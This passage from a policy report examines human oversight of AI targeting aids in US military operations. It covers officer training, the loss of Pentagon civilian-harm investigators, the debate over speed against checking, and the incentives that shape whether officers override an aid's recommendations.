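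CSET also proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, that units be certified regularly, and that each unit have a responsible-AI officer. This officer would teach colleagues about the aid, keep the unit's incident records and report to a higher authority. Having such an officer to tell might have helped the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019. But unless the officer had the authority to get a record changed, or at least to block a target while someone checked it, the warning would only end up in a second unconnected system.

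Much less is public about what training teaches. West Point cadets learn about AI, but the experiment there did not test whether those lessons made them better at spotting wrong advice. According to Just Security, none of the Senate's proposals describe what effective training should contain or how it should deal with automation bias. One of them, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, would at least make the Pentagon assess where AI improves human performance and where it degrades it.

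A legal duty to train people to question an aid could therefore produce anything from a slide show to a serious exercise. Requiring a planted-error exercise like the one in the previous section would be more useful.

### The loss of civilian-harm staff

An incident repository depends on the military knowing what went wrong, and the bodies that investigate civilian harm have shrunk. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives to prevent and respond to such harm. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025, but had fully implemented none by the end of fiscal year 2025.

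Some of the problems were bureaucratic. Fifteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide until December 2024 which offices were primarily responsible for the actions. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department's components had already ended funding for a shared data platform, stopped the committee's meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm personnel and functions by March 2025.

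The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The recommendation to draw up a compliance plan remains unresolved because the Under Secretary for Policy did not agree that one was needed.

A former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). An analysis in Just Security questions the office's political independence after the dismissal of the previous inspector general, but says many of the findings match earlier outside research. Both criticisms suggest that the report understates the problem, so its unfavourable findings are probably reliable.

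These cuts affect detection as well as compensation and apologies. Civilian-harm investigations are one of the few ways to learn afterwards that an approved target was wrong. The Intercept reports that the top US commander for the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and that the defunded platform could have helped. Without such investigations, an incident repository would contain mostly software crashes and other obvious faults.

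Two inquiries could make more information public. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had dedicated civilian-harm staff for developing, testing and fielding weapons. In May the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of US Southern Command's targeting cycle, which may show how one command applies its checks.

### The dispute over tempo

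The argument for fewer checks is that delay helps the enemy. A rocket launcher may move within minutes, and an opponent who uses AI to find targets faster can strike first. Hegseth said on 30 September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises concerns about autonomous targeting but accepts that there is a serious case for AI that handles information faster than any human team can. On this view, a staff that checks every recommendation slowly loses most of the aid's benefit, and the delay may endanger its own troops.

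Critics counter that human approval isn't control if the person approving lacks time or information. Oliverio reports that witnesses at a 16 September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission is a congressional body that investigates human rights but cannot pass laws. The hearing is better evidence of the critics' position than of how staffs work. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, who came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or a supplier.

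Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time pressure that comes from the situation, as when a nuclear missile may arrive within 30 minutes, and time pressure that superiors create by expecting people to keep up with the software. Even when the situation itself leaves little time, an aid may save less of it than it seems to. If the aid detects a launch three minutes sooner but its output takes five minutes to verify, decision-makers have two fewer minutes to decide.

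The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, whereas the school at Minab had been in the same place for years. Striking many sites at once on the first day has military value, because a surprised enemy can't disperse or hide. That is a reason to finish checking fixed sites before the war, or to leave the doubtful ones for the second day, since a building is still a less urgent target than a moving launcher.

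Some proposed safeguards would be very slow. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. For 1,000 targets, with three stages and ten minutes per review, that would take 500 hours of work, or just over two days for 20 people on twelve-hour shifts. If staff instead made one additional ten-minute check of only the 100 fixed targets nearest to civilians, ten analysts could finish in under two hours. This would miss errors in the other targets, but few commanders could object that a two-hour delay took away their advantage of speed.

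The essay in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to speed up oversight too, for example by having a second system argue against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This might help identify targets that are lawful but unwise, though much less so false records if both systems use the same database.

### Having the right to override and being able to use it

Almost every rule and bill described here preserves a person's authority to reject what a system recommends. Just Security points out that the Senate's proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence that person needs. An officer who lacks these may be unable to tell which recommended targets she should reject, even though she has the authority to reject any of them.

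Rank can make the right to override an aid harder to use. A sergeant who thinks the aid is wrong may have to contradict a colonel who has already endorsed its list. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that subordinates may copy the lenient attitude of senior colleagues, especially if superiors reward it. One remedy is to have the most junior reviewer record a judgment before anyone senior does. If the reports about approvals before the Minab strike are right, seniority doesn't guarantee caution.

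Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that officers will be held personally responsible if they override an aid and the result is bad, but can blame the software if they follow it. An Israeli source quoted in their chapter said that members of a targeting team were judged by how many targets they generated.

Suppose a command considers a mistaken strike ten times as bad as a missed target. Its officers should then reject any recommendation with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. But suppose an officer expects to suffer only twice as much for a mistaken strike as for a missed target, because investigations are rare and everyone else approved the strike too. It is then in her interest to reject a recommendation only if its chance of error exceeds 33%. She will approve those with a 9% to 33% chance of error, even though the command would want her to reject them and she may suspect that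 something is wrong.

According to the essay in War on the Rocks, however, commanders have every reason to want good safeguards, because a wrong strike could end their careers or even send them to prison. In practice, the Navy blamed Gettysburg's captain, but the investigators of the 2018 strike in Somalia found no one at fault. An officer deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to what happened to colleagues than to what the directive allows.

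Headquarters can change that balance without a new law. It can stop measuring performance by the number of targets approved. It can also let an officer's objection put a target on hold temporarily, as with the one-day block suggested earlier, so that objecting risks a short delay rather than the loss of the target.
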